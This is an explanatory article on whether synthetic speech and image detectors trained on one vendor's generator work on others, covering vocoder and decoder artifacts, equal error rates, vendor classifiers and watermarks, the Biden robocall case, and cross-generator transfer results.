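# Testing whether a synthetic media detector built on one vendor's generator works on others

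## Detectors, generators and how detection is scored

Synthetic media detection is the task of deciding whether a recording, photograph or video is genuine or came from a generator, a model or service that produces speech, images or video. A detector is a classifier that gives each file a score used to make that decision. Some vendors, the companies behind the generators, also build detectors. Meta withheld its Voicebox speech generator because of the risk of misuse, but built a detector that it claimed was highly effective, as King (2026) recounts in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*. A detector that works on one company's output may or may not work on another's, depending on whether it picks up signs common to synthetic speech or traces peculiar to one product.

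### How generators produce speech and images

A text-to-speech system works in stages. The front-end turns written text into instructions for speaking, so that "£1.99" becomes "one pound ninety nine", and in many systems it also fixes the pronunciation of each word. An acoustic model then predicts what the speech should sound like, often as a mel spectrogram, a grid showing how much energy each frequency band holds at each moment, with the bands spaced to roughly match human hearing. The grid lacks some of the information in a sound wave. A neural vocoder, a network trained on natural recordings, converts the grid into a waveform, typically 24,000 numbers for every second of speech.

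Many of the newest systems use audio tokens instead of a spectrogram. The tokens come from a neural audio codec, a pair of networks usually designed for compression. The encoder turns a waveform into a sequence of tokens drawn from a fixed list, and the decoder turns the tokens back into a waveform. To generate speech, a language model much like those that write text predicts the tokens one after another, and the decoder converts them to audio in place of a vocoder. Speech generators now use EnCodec and the Descript Audio Codec, which both began as compression tools.

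Voice conversion starts from a recording instead of a text. An encoder extracts what was said and removes as much of the source speaker's identity as it can. The system then adds a numerical description of the target speaker and generates new speech in that voice. Voice cloning combines a text with a short sample of the target's voice. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) shows the standard pipelines for text-to-speech, voice conversion and voice cloning, which all end in a vocoder even though their inputs differ.

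Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a type of image generator that uses an autoencoder. The autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a small grid of numbers called a latent code, and a decoder, which expands the code into pixels. The diffusion process works only on the latent code, starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The decoder then produces every pixel of the finished image.

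### Why the last stage leaves artifacts

An artifact is a measurable trace that generation leaves in a file. A good vocoder can take apart a natural recording and rebuild it almost perfectly. But in a speech generator, the vocoder works from an acoustic model's predictions, which never quite match real speech. King concludes that every synthetic waveform therefore contains artifacts, audible or not. These artifacts run through the whole signal, unlike a mispronounced word, which affects only a moment of it.

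The cause is easier to isolate for images. The latent code has little room for fine random detail such as camera sensor noise, so the decoder's output is weaker at high frequencies than a photograph. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) studied inpainting, where a generator fills in one region of a real photograph, and measured the change in the unedited regions. Encoding and decoding a photograph with the autoencoder, without generating anything, reproduced 97% of that change.

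If the artifact comes from a component, products that share the component may share the artifact. Published systems, at least, often share components. Training a vocoder takes a lot of computing power, and King notes that developers have settled on a few, such as HiFi-GAN and BigVGAN, that sound good and come with open code and trained weights.

Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Distinguishing Neural Speech Synthesis Models Through Fingerprints in Speech Waveforms*, tested how far the vocoder's traces dominate those of the acoustic model. They built speech generators by pairing several acoustic models with several vocoders, then trained classifiers to identify one component or the other. A classifier trained to identify the vocoder kept an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and completeness) of 98.4% when the acoustic model was one absent from its training data. A classifier trained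 to identify the acoustic model, using speech from a single vocoder, fell to 10% when the vocoder changed. The acoustic model leaves its own trace, which a classifier could learn when the training files covered several vocoders, but an unfamiliar vocoder hides it. These scores measure how well classifiers identify the source of generated speech, so they show where the strongest traces lie but not how well a detector would separate real speech from fake.

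It is harder to say how much two products have to share, because vocoders of the same design have both common and individual traits. In the same experiments, a classifier could tell apart vocoders of one design that differed only in the random seed used to start their training, with an F1 score of 95.7%. Another classifier, trained on one example of each of four vocoder designs, could still recognise the design of versions trained with other settings, with an F1 score of 91.2%. Developers also sometimes fine-tune a vocoder to suit a particular acoustic model, so two vendors can start from the same published vocoder and end up with different ones.

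The evidence from images is clearer. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) tests an image by passing it through an autoencoder. An image that has already come out of that autoencoder's decoder hardly changes, while a real photograph changes more. With the threshold set so that 5% of real photographs were falsely flagged, the original Stable Diffusion 1 decoder detected 99% of images from version 1.4, while a fine-tuned variant of that decoder detected 26%. One public repository held two slightly different versions of the Stable Diffusion XL autoencoder. On the same images, one version detected 7% and the other 100%. Pandey identified the matching version only after the first had failed, which calls for some caution, but the gap is far too large to be noise.

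When products from different companies use exactly the same decoder, its trace appears in images from each of them. Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Huawei's Wukong all use the original decoder. In Pandey's tests, the autoencoder with that decoder was the best single one for detecting their images, though by a modest margin. After all the files had been JPEG-compressed, it detected 66% of the pooled images, compared with 52% for the fine-tuned variant.

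A detector trained on one decoder's output can still learn features that other generators share. *Detecting AutoEncoder is Enough to Catch LDM Generated Images*, a 2024 paper, reported that a detector could catch latent diffusion images after training on autoencoder copies of real pictures, with no generated images at all. Pandey later trained a detector in a similar way, making the copies with one Stable Diffusion autoencoder. It caught an average of 87.5% of synthetic images across eight generators, again at a 5% false alarm rate, but only 64.2% for the worst of the eight.

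The last stage also leaves its trace on genuine speech, or anything else, that passes through it. Cuccovillo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection*, argue that most current speech detectors respond to vocoder traces rather than to faults in the speech itself. They passed the genuine recordings in a standard test set through neural codecs. Although the words and the voices were still real, recent detectors performed markedly worse with all but one codec.

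### How developers train a detector

Training starts with a collection of files labelled genuine or synthetic. For each file, the detector produces a number *p* between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the file is synthetic. Training usually adjusts the detector's internal weights to reduce the average loss over the collection, where the loss is −log *p* for a synthetic file and −log(1 − *p*) for a genuine one. This loss is large when the detector is confident and wrong, and close to zero when it is confident and right.

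That formula has no term for how the files were made. Any difference that separates the two groups lowers the loss, whether it is an artifact of all vocoders, an artifact of one, or a shortcut unrelated to generation, such as file compression. If every synthetic file comes from one vendor, training does not favor signs common to all vocoders over signs specific to that vendor.

The detector has to turn a file into features before classifying it, and speech researchers do this in several ways. In the oldest method, engineers write a formula that summarises the shape of the sound spectrum. King suggests that such features remain useful because engineers designed them with genuine speech in mind, so they do not fit any particular kind of fake too closely.

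Other detectors learn their features directly from the raw waveform. RawNet2 and its successor AASIST, two widely used designs, begin with a bank of filters that each pass one band of frequencies, and training can set where each band lies. According to Cuccovillo and colleagues, detectors of this kind tend to settle on a few bands at the very top and bottom of the frequency range, where there is little speech, which makes them perform worse on unfamiliar material.

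Most of the strongest recent speech detectors extract features with a self-supervised model, which first trains on a large body of unlabelled speech. In wav2vec 2.0, the best-known example, the training procedure hides part of a recording, and the network must pick the correct representation of the missing part from a set that also contains wrong ones. XLS-R, a later version, was trained this way on speech in 128 languages. *Anti-Spoofing Using Transfer Learning with Variational Information Bottleneck*, a 2022 paper, describes the second phase, in which developers attach a small prediction network to the model's output and fine-tune the whole model on labelled examples of genuine and synthetic speech.

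The model learns a rich description of real speech before it is trained on any fakes, which is a good reason to expect better results on new generators but doesn't guarantee them. Fine-tuning still uses synthetic files, and King warns that it can raise accuracy on the kinds of fake in the training set while lowering it on others. Even a detector with an excellent general model of speech can end up relying on traits specific to one vendor's vocoder.

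### Missed fakes, false alarms and the equal error rate

Whatever its features, the detector ends with a score, and somebody has to choose a threshold. Take the convention that higher scores mean "more likely synthetic" and that every file at or above the threshold counts as synthetic. The detector can then go wrong in two ways. A missed fake is a synthetic file that it accepts as genuine. A false alarm is a genuine file that it calls synthetic. (Papers from ASVspoof, a long-running series of public contests in detecting synthetic speech, use the words the other way round: their "miss" is a false alarm here, and their "false alarm" is a missed fake.)

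Suppose a detector scores ten genuine and ten synthetic recordings on a scale from 0 to 100:

- Genuine: 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, 45, 60, 75
- Synthetic: 40, 50, 65, 70, 80, 85, 90, 92, 95, 98

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other.

| Threshold | False alarms | Missed fakes |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| 55 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 78 | 0 of 10 (0%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |

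At a threshold of 55, both rates are 20%. This shared value is the equal error rate (EER). A lower EER is better. An EER of 0% means that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly, while guessing would give 50%. The measure is popular because it summarizes a detector's performance in one number without requiring a choice of threshold. *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0 and data augmentation*, a 2022 paper, cites earlier work in which replacing hand-made features with a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 model cut the EER by 68% and 79% on two ASVspoof test sets. These are relative reductions, so an EER of 10% would fall to 3.2% on the first set and 2.1% on the second.

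The EER can hide how many fakes a detector would miss when the generator changes. Suppose the same detector scores ten recordings from a second vendor at 12, 18, 28, 33, 38, 48, 52, 58, 72 and 88, and the genuine recordings keep their earlier scores. The two error rates now meet at a threshold of 34, where each is 40%, but a user who kept the old threshold of 55 would miss seven of the ten fakes. The EER uses whichever threshold balances the two error rates on each test set, and finding it requires the labels. A detector in use needs a threshold set in advance. Choosing one depends on how serious each kind of error is and on the calibration of the scores, that is, how well they can be read as strength of evidence.

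### Three kinds of novelty

Test files should be new to the detector, but they can be new in different ways, and a good result on one kind of new file is only weak evidence of how the detector will do on the others.

The mildest change between training and test data is new content, such as different sentences, different speakers or perhaps another language, from a generator the detector was trained on. A developer who shuffles one vendor's files and sets a fifth of them aside for testing has tested only how the detector handles new content, and the test files may not even include new speakers.

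New recording conditions are a second kind. The generator stays the same, but the sound has passed through a different room, microphone or telephone line. When Zhang and colleagues tested their vocoder classifier this way, background noise had little effect at the levels they used. The F1 score was 98.2% with the milder noise and 97.0% with the stronger. Simulated echo lowered the score more, to 86.0%, and to 83.4% when the echo lasted longer.

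The important test for a detector built on one vendor's output is a new generator, and King calls generalisation to unseen methods the hardest problem in the field. In *Exposing AI-Synthesized Human Voices Using Neural Vocoder Artifacts*, Sun, Jia and colleagues (2023) trained a detector to identify the vocoder as well as to separate real from fake, reasoning that most fake speech passes through a vocoder. The detector learned vocoder artifacts but, according to Cuccovillo and colleagues, rarely flagged audio from vocoders missing from its training set. Even a small change to a generator can matter. King describes experiments in which some detectors did worse on a generation method they had trained on after researchers changed only the method's training data, the number of bands in its spectrogram or a random seed. Two versions of one product therefore count as two generators.

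The three kinds of novelty tend to occur together. A second vendor's files will usually feature different voices reading different sentences, often at a different sampling rate or in a different file format. If the detector then does badly, the cause may be the generator or any of these other differences. To find out which, an evaluator has to produce the same sentences in matching voices with both generators, process all the files the same way, and compare the scores.

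## Deciding what a vendor-based detector claims to recognise

Before comparing scores across generators, an evaluator has to decide what a positive result means. It could mean that one vendor's generator made the file, or only that some generator did. Users often want to know whether the file is genuine, which is a different question. The same score can be strong evidence for one of these claims and almost none for another.

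If a vendor's generator made a file, the file is synthetic, so good evidence for the vendor is also good evidence of a fake. Ruling out one vendor does not show that a file is real, because another generator could have made it. A vendor-specific detector only has to recognise one company's output, so it is working correctly when it returns a negative on a fake from another source.

| Claim | What a positive result supports | What a negative result supports |
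|---|---|---|
| "This vendor made it" | The file came from this vendor, if the tool rarely flags other vendors' output | The file did not come from this vendor, if the tool rarely misses its output; another generator may have made it |
| "Some generator made it" | The file is synthetic, whatever its source | The file is probably genuine, if the tool catches most of the generators in circulation |
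| "It is genuine" | A camera or microphone recorded it, if there is direct evidence of that | Very little, since many genuine files come with no such evidence |

A detector's low score does not prove on its own that a file is genuine, because it only means that the detector did not find the patterns it was trained to detect. Direct evidence has to come from another source, such as Content Credentials, a signed record of a file's origin and history that is attached to the file as metadata. According to OpenAI's help pages, camera manufacturers and news organisations use the standard to certify their own media.

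To check the claim "this vendor made it", an evaluator needs three rates: how often the detector flags the vendor's own output, other vendors' output, and genuine files. OpenAI published all three for an image classifier in 2024. It has since moved to other methods, but the figures are still a good worked example.

### OpenAI's DALL-E 3 classifier

OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) reports internal tests of an early version of a classifier that estimates how likely it is that an image came from DALL-E 3, OpenAI's latest image generator at the time. The classifier flagged about 98% of DALL-E 3 images, fewer than 0.5% of images not made by AI, and 5 to 10% of images from other AI models. Compression, cropping and changes in saturation had little effect, but some other modifications lowered its performance.

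Whether it is an error to flag 5 to 10% of images from other generators depends on the claim. If the claim is "DALL-E 3 made it", each of those flags is a false attribution, and the rate should be as low as possible. If someone uses the tool as a general detector, the same flags are correct, and the other 90 to 95% of images are missed fakes. OpenAI did not present it as a general detector, and said it had not designed the tool for images from popular generators such as Midjourney, according to The Star's *OpenAI releases ‘deepfake’ detector to disinformation researchers* (2024).

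How badly the tool would do as a general detector depends on DALL-E 3's share of the fakes. Suppose the share is 20%, and take 7.5% as the middle of OpenAI's range for other models. The overall catch rate is then

0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 7.5% = 19.6% + 6% = 25.6%.

With a 50% market share for the vendor, the same classifier would have an overall detection rate of about 53%, and with a 5% share the rate would be 12%. A vendor's headline figure is therefore a poor guide to general detection unless the vendor dominates the market, and even then it is useful only until users move to another generator or a newer version.

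We can use the same assumptions to judge how informative a single result is. If a test set has 2,000 images, half of them genuine, and the classifier flags 0.5% of the genuine ones, it wrongly flags five images.

| Source of the image | Images | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 200 | 196 | 4 |
| Other generators | 800 | 60 | 740 |
| Genuine | 1,000 | 5 | 995 |
| Total | 2,000 | 261 | 1,739 |

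Of the 261 flagged images, 256 are synthetic (98%), but only 196 came from DALL-E 3 (75%). A positive result is therefore better evidence that an image is synthetic than that DALL-E 3 made it, even though OpenAI built the tool to recognise DALL-E 3. A negative result nearly rules out DALL-E 3, which made only 4 of the 1,739 unflagged images. But it is only weak evidence that an image is real, since 43% of the unflagged images are synthetic, compared with half of all the images tested.

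The positive result looks this strong partly because fakes are so common in the example. If only 1,000 of 100,000 images were synthetic, with the same mix of generators, the classifier would flag 256 fakes and up to 495 genuine images, so about two-thirds of its flags could be false alarms.

OpenAI also gave one range for all the other models together. An average of 7.5% could come from a classifier that flags a small share of every generator's output, or from one that flags half of a single generator's output and none of the rest. The second pattern is plausible when two products share a decoder, and it would make attribution unreliable for the vendors whose generators are most alike. An evaluator should ask for the rate on each generator separately.

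### What OpenAI offers now

In May 2026 OpenAI introduced a public verification page that looks for signals the company deliberately adds to its output. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes two of these signals, Content Credentials and Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, SynthID. Unlike an artifact, a watermark is a pattern the vendor puts into the file so that matching software can find it later. In July OpenAI extended the check to audio and let developers run it from their own software.

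The claim is again about one vendor, and OpenAI now states it more carefully. A detected signal shows that an OpenAI tool processed the file, but not how much of it the tool generated, since a user may have uploaded a photograph for editing. *Content provenance*, OpenAI's developer guide, advises users to treat "not detected" as an absence of evidence, because editing can strip the metadata or weaken the watermark, and older models may never have added either.

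According to the guide, the Content Credentials check returns "detected" only if the signed record names OpenAI as the issuer and lists AI generation. If another company issued the record, the check returns "not detected", even when the record is valid and states that AI generated the image. The other company's name may still appear in a separate field of the response, but software that reads only the main outcome would miss a signed statement that the image is synthetic.

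Google's equivalent covers more companies but has the same kind of limit. It opened to the public in October 2026 and recognises watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean internet company (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Google describes the site as "not a general AI detector".

A missing watermark does not help distinguish genuine files from fakes made by vendors outside the watermarking scheme, because neither has the mark. If a perfect watermark detector finds all 200 images from one vendor in the 2,000-image example and flags nothing else, 800 fakes from other vendors and 1,000 genuine images remain. The ratio between those two groups is 4 to 5, as it was before the check. A classifier that learned artifacts has some chance of catching another vendor's output, because generators can share components, but a watermark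 detector would flag it only by error.

### ElevenLabs' classifier and its watermark detector

ElevenLabs, which sells a widely used voice generator, released its AI Speech Classifier in 2023. At launch, it reported accuracy above 99% on unmodified audio and above 90% after a codec or added reverberation, with lower figures after heavier processing. The company acknowledged that the classifier missed much of the content from other commercial and open-source models, yet it once claimed on its website that the tool also detected other providers' audio. Independent research found poor results on such audio, according to Michigan Public's *Using AI to detect AI-generated deepfakes can work for audio* (2024), and the claim no longer appears on the website.

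ElevenLabs' current documentation, *Audio detector*, reports 99% precision and 80% recall for the classifier on unmodified files. 80% recall means that the classifier misses one in five ElevenLabs files, even when they are unmodified. Precision is the share of flagged files that actually come from ElevenLabs, and it depends on the mix of files in the test. If half the test files came from ElevenLabs, 99% precision would mean that the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.8% of the others. With the same error rates, precision would drop to about 50% in a collection where only one file in a hundred comes from ElevenLabs. ElevenLabs does not give the mix or say whether the other files included speech from rival generators, which would be a harder test.

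ElevenLabs now calls its classifier a legacy tool that works only on audio from older text-to-speech models. Its *AI Speech Classifier* page has carried a warning that the tool does not reliably classify audio from Eleven v3, a later model. Since each version counts as a separate generator, an accurate description of what the classifier recognised would have been "one of these older models made it" rather than the broader "this vendor made it".

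ElevenLabs now recommends its Audio Detector, which first looks for a SynthID watermark and runs the old classifier if it finds none. A positive from either check produces a positive result. The watermark should be much stronger evidence. ElevenLabs says that it survives trimming, speed changes and format conversion, and that nobody can copy it onto audio from elsewhere (Fletcher, *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*). An evaluator should record which check produced a positive, because the two have different error rates and only the classifier could be relying on learned artifacts.

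The combined tool still has gaps. According to ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*, no audio from before June 2026 has the watermark, and the rollout began with free users' text-to-speech. A clip made with Eleven v3 in 2025 therefore has no watermark, and the classifier is unreliable on that model's output. ElevenLabs also offers other companies' models through its platform and generally does not watermark their output, so a file from the vendor's website can still test negative.

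Vendors that use the same watermarking technology cannot necessarily read each other's watermarks. ElevenLabs uses SynthID, but says in *How can I check whether a piece of audio was generated* that its detector cannot read the SynthID watermarks of Google, Nvidia or OpenAI. At the time of writing, Google's tools could not read ElevenLabs' watermarks either. A journalist with a recording of unknown origin would have to try several vendors' sites, and even if none found a watermark, the recording could still have come from a generator that doesn't add one.

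### The Biden robocall

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a synthetic copy of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The case is a useful test because investigators later established how the recording was made. An acquaintance of the political consultant behind the calls made it with ElevenLabs software, according to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) in which the FCC, the US communications regulator, fined the consultant $6 million.

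Pindrop, a voice-security company, had named ElevenLabs within days. Its analysts removed silence and noise from the recording, divided it into 155 quarter-second segments, and compared its traces with those of 122 speech generators. *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* (Balasubramaniyan, 2024) reported that the best match, with a stated likelihood of 99%, was "ElevenLabs or a TTS [text-to-speech] system using similar components". Pindrop then ran the audio through ElevenLabs' own classifier, which returned an 84% probability that ElevenLabs had generated it.

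This positive was useful because it pointed investigators to a company with customer records, whereas a general detector could have shown only that the voice was fake. ElevenLabs learned of Pindrop's findings, traced the recording to a user and suspended the account, according to an unnamed source quoted by Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs ... to ban account*. The 84% score was a second check, since Pindrop had already settled on ElevenLabs by its own method. Balasubramaniyan does not say how often the classifier would give such a score to another vendor's speech after the same cleaning.

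The same classifier's negative results were badly wrong. When Murphy and colleagues uploaded a copy from the state attorney general's office, it returned 2%. It returned 84% only for the version that Pindrop had cleaned. In March, Tuquero (2024) repeated the test in *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing* with a copy from the same office and also got 2%, with the verdict "very unlikely". The classifier should have recognised this generator, so the likely cause is degradation of the audio after it was generated. The available copies were recordings of a phone call, and a moderator on ElevenLabs' support forum said that the classifier needed the raw file. Anyone who read the 2% as a sign that the recording was genuine would have wrongly trusted a vendor-specific negative on degraded audio and wrongly assumed that it ruled out every other generator.

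The "similar components" Pindrop mentioned also limit attribution. If two vendors use the same vocoder, a detector may recognise its traces without being able to tell which vendor made the audio. Pindrop faced this problem later in 2024, when it traced a fake recording of Vice President Kamala Harris to TorToise, an open-source speech generator. *Pindrop Tracks Down the Source of Kamala Harris Deepfake* reports that the company's product chief acknowledged a commercial vendor might be reusing TorToise. Identifying TorToise therefore might not identify the service used to make the recording.

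### What vendors share, and what each kind of access can bias

Vendors also help people outside the company study detection in several ways, each of which introduces a different bias. They may supply synthetic files for training, let outsiders try a finished detector, or give researchers access to a generator.

Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, has an agreement to train on speech from ElevenLabs' existing and future models. In ElevenLabs' *Advancing AI Safety with Reality Defender*, Reality Defender says this speech makes up more than 295 hours, or about 20%, of its total training data. If half of that total were genuine speech, ElevenLabs would account for 40% of the synthetic speech, enough to bias the detector towards this one vendor's artifacts.

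Convenience can add to the imbalance. Reality Defender says that it can generate and process data at least ten times faster with ElevenLabs than with other platforms. That is a good reason to use more ElevenLabs data, but it doesn't show that the data is representative. ElevenLabs also offers academics free access, which may increase its share of university datasets too.

Reality Defender claims that its detector can identify synthetic speech "regardless of its origin". This means recognising that some generator made the speech, and the remaining 80% of the data may well support that claim. But the post reports no error rates for ElevenLabs or any other vendor. The claim needs results on generators whose output was not used in training, and a vendor's own samples cannot provide those.

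What outsiders can learn about a finished detector depends on their access to it, although access doesn't change how the detector was trained. OpenAI invited research labs and journalism nonprofits to apply to test the DALL-E 3 classifier, partly to enable independent research on how well it worked. Testers with this access can run their own files, including images from other vendors' generators, and check the vendor's figures. But the vendor chooses the testers, and the tool still detects only what it was built to detect. OpenAI's present verification service is open to developers, with strict limits on the number of checks. Its guidance forbids repeated queries aimed at removing or evading a watermark, which is a sensible precaution but also keeps honest testers from trying what an attacker would try.

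Researchers can use a vendor's generator to study people rather than automated detectors. Under a three-year partnership, ElevenLabs is giving the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, the use of its voice models. ElevenLabs says the researchers will examine how well people can tell a human from an AI agent in conversation, and whether people behave differently or disclose more depending on which they believe they are talking to. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026) also refers to controlled studies of whether people can detect AI-generated voices.

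The same goes for a project at the universities of York and Southampton, described in University of York's *Sir Michael Caine lends his voice to AI deepfake research* (2026). Listeners will compare genuine recordings of the actor with a licensed replica from ElevenLabs, and the researchers will look for linguistic features that distinguish the replica. York's YorVoice project funds the study. The possible bias comes from the material, which is one famous voice copied with permission by one vendor. A feature that exposes this replica might be absent from another company's clone of a less familiar speaker. The listeners' scores also will not predict a detector's, because a detector can use traces that people cannot hear.

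A detection company with vendor access to samples from a future model can train on them before the public, including fraudsters, can use that model, instead of starting to collect samples after the release. This helps most when many people use the generator. ElevenLabs' voices are common enough that its classifier was among the first Siwei Lyu, a specialist in media forensics at the University at Buffalo, tried when tracing a fake, he told Murphy and colleagues.

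Suppose a generator accounts for 40% of the fakes in circulation, and training on samples from its vendor raises a detector's catch rate on that generator from 30% to 90%. The overall catch rate rises by 24 percentage points even if the detector learns nothing about other generators. If its catch rate on the others fell from 50% to 40%, the overall gain would still be 18 points. A user facing that mix of fakes should want the samples, but the gain would not be evidence that the detector had learned signs common to synthetic speech.

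False alarms also need checking. In 2024 the US broadcaster NPR ran an informal experiment, carried by Michigan Public, in which it sent 84 short clips to several detection companies. About half the clips were clones from the vendor PlayHT. The tool from one company, AI or Not, missed most of the clones. After NPR told the company which generator it had used, AI or Not released an updated model that caught most of them but also labelled more of the real reporters' voices as fake.

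## Measuring transfer from one generator to others

Researchers can test whether a detector has learned one vendor's artifacts by training it on a single generator and testing it on several. They repeat this with each generator and arrange the results in a table, with a row for each training generator and a column for each test generator. The detector's design, the genuine media and the number of training files should stay the same, so that only the generator changes.

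The diagonal of the table holds each detector's results on new files from the generator it was trained on. A bad result there means that training did not work, so the rest of the row is a poor guide to transfer. Otherwise, the rest of the row shows how well training on one generator carries over to others. A column shows how hard one generator's files are to detect for detectors trained on other generators. A detector would do about as well off the diagonal as on it if it relied only on signs shared by all generators, but no better than chance on other products if it relied only on one product's artifacts. Each pair of generators appears twice, once with each as the training generator, and the two results can be very different.

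### Two vendors' images

*SciFigDetect* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of two vendors. The researchers collected 72,965 figures from openly licensed scientific papers and made 150,807 synthetic counterparts with Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT-image-1.5. AI agents read each paper and its figure, wrote a prompt, and rejected generated images that scored badly for accuracy, style or logic. The researchers then converted every file to PNG, resized each synthetic figure to match its original, and cropped the blank margins that the OpenAI model tends to add. They split the data by paper, so no paper appeared in both training and testing.

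They trained nine detectors this way. Of these, Effort had the best overall result after training on both generators. It adapts a large pretrained vision model and was designed to generalise to new generators.

| Effort trained on | Nano Banana figures caught | GPT figures caught | Real figures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 97.57% | 28.40% | 99.72% |
| GPT | 51.95% | 98.99% | 99.92% |
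| Both | 92.63% | 95.81% | 98.30% |

Each percentage is the detector's accuracy on one group of files at a fixed threshold of 0.5, averaged over ten ways of splitting the data. The drop from 97.57% to 28.40% therefore means that a detector trained on Google's output missed 71.6% of OpenAI's. The detector still did better than chance, since random guessing with the same false alarm rate, 0.28%, would have caught only 0.28% of the GPT figures. Some of what it learned therefore carried over. A lower threshold would have caught more of the GPT figures but also raised more false alarms, and accuracy at a single threshold doesn't show how many more of each.

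Which direction transfers better depends on the detector as well as on the generators. The Effort detector transferred better from GPT to Nano Banana than the other way round, but most of the other detectors showed the opposite pattern. On average, the nine detectors caught 48.7% of GPT figures when trained on Nano Banana, but only 26.1% of Nano Banana figures when trained on GPT.

One detector, NPR, appeared to avoid the general failure to transfer, partly because it labeled more figures of every kind as synthetic. After training on Nano Banana, it detected 87.69% of GPT figures but correctly classified only 65.80% of real ones, a false alarm rate of 34%. A transfer table that omits genuine files would not show these false alarms.

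Joint training largely closed the gap for Effort and NPR, although Effort's false alarm rate rose to 1.7%. It didn't help every design. PatchFor, which classifies an image from small patches, caught 95.14% of GPT figures after joint training but only 11.58% of Nano Banana figures. Because joint training uses images from both generators, even Effort's good result doesn't show how well it would work on a third vendor's generator.

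### Tables for speech

In *SpeechFake*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2025) assembled more than three million synthetic clips from 30 open-source tools and 10 commercial services. For their main transfer experiment, they grouped the open-source tools into three types: text-to-speech, voice cloning or conversion, and vocoders that rebuild genuine recordings. On each type, they trained AASIST, which learns from the raw waveform, and a second detector that puts a pretrained XLS-R model in front of AASIST. Each cell below gives the EER for plain AASIST first, then for the version with XLS-R.

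| Trained on | Text-to-speech | Voice cloning or conversion | Vocoders | Ten commercial services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-speech | 0.44% / 1.01% | 16.85% / 9.78% | 25.66% / 14.34% | 0.53% / 0.20% |
| Voice cloning or conversion | 18.71% / 5.81% | 2.18% / 3.82% | 35.31% / 18.26% | 14.34% / 9.35% |
| Vocoders | 23.44% / 9.34% | 41.63% / 17.38% | 9.53% / 7.77% | 26.87% / 23.79% |

Of the three types, each detector did best on the one it was trained on. But the detectors trained on text-to-speech also did well on commercial services absent from training, with EERs of 0.53% and 0.20% (last column). This test was easier than it sounds because the services were all text-to-speech products, the training group contained 18 different text-to-speech tools, and the genuine recordings came from the same four collections as those used in training. One of the 18 tools, EdgeTTS, gives access to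 Microsoft's online voices, and Microsoft was among the ten services. The result is good evidence that training on many text-to-speech systems carries over to others, but it does not test training on one vendor's generator.

The same researchers also trained detectors on eight recent generators one at a time. Error rates were low on the training generator and much higher on most of the others, with isolated exceptions, such as a detector trained on FireRedTTS that did well on ChatTTS. New speakers made little difference. Replacing all the real and synthetic speakers with new ones raised the EER of an AASIST detector trained on a single generator, TorToiSe, from 0.06% to 0.43%.

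Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AUDETER*, controlled the comparison more tightly. For each genuine recording, they generated the same words with 11 text-to-speech systems and also passed the recording through 10 vocoders. They then trained detectors built on XLS-R, each with fakes from a single generator. The table gives EERs on new sentences. ChatTTS appears only as a test generator. The genuine speech for both training and these tests came from Common Voice, a public collection of recordings made by volunteers.

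| Trained on | Spark-TTS | F5-TTS | Fish-Speech | XTTS | VITS | ChatTTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spark-TTS | 0.1% | 3.0% | 12.6% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 52.8% |
| F5-TTS | 9.1% | 0.0% | 21.9% | 0.4% | 8.0% | 44.6% |
| Fish-Speech | 17.6% | 43.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 36.3% |
| XTTS | 24.6% | 51.9% | 24.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 58.6% |
| VITS | 7.6% | 35.1% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 57.2% |

Detectors were close to perfect on the generator they were trained on, but their results on other generators ranged from perfect separation to worse than chance. Every detector caught XTTS almost without error, whatever it had trained on, and every detector failed badly on ChatTTS. A vendor could therefore overstate transfer, or a critic understate it, by reporting results for only one of these two generators.

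Transfer between F5-TTS and XTTS is almost entirely one-way, from F5-TTS to XTTS. Training on F5-TTS gave an EER of 0.4% on XTTS, while training on XTTS gave 51.9% on F5-TTS. One possible explanation is that XTTS leaves two traces, only one of which F5-TTS also leaves. A detector trained on F5-TTS would have to learn the shared trace, so it would also detect XTTS. Training on XTTS could produce a detector that relies on the other trace and therefore misses F5-TTS. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would account for how a generator can be easy to detect and still be a poor choice for training.

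A detector's error rate can vary widely between voices from the same generator. AUDETER includes speech from five default voices of OpenVoice, a voice-cloning system. The detector trained on Spark-TTS had EERs of 32.9%, 3.2%, 40.7%, 0.1% and 0.5% on those voices. New speakers hardly mattered in the TorToiSe experiment, but that detector was tested on the generator it had trained on. When a detector hasn't trained on a generator, the choice of voice can determine whether it seems to transfer, so an evaluator should test several voices from each vendor.

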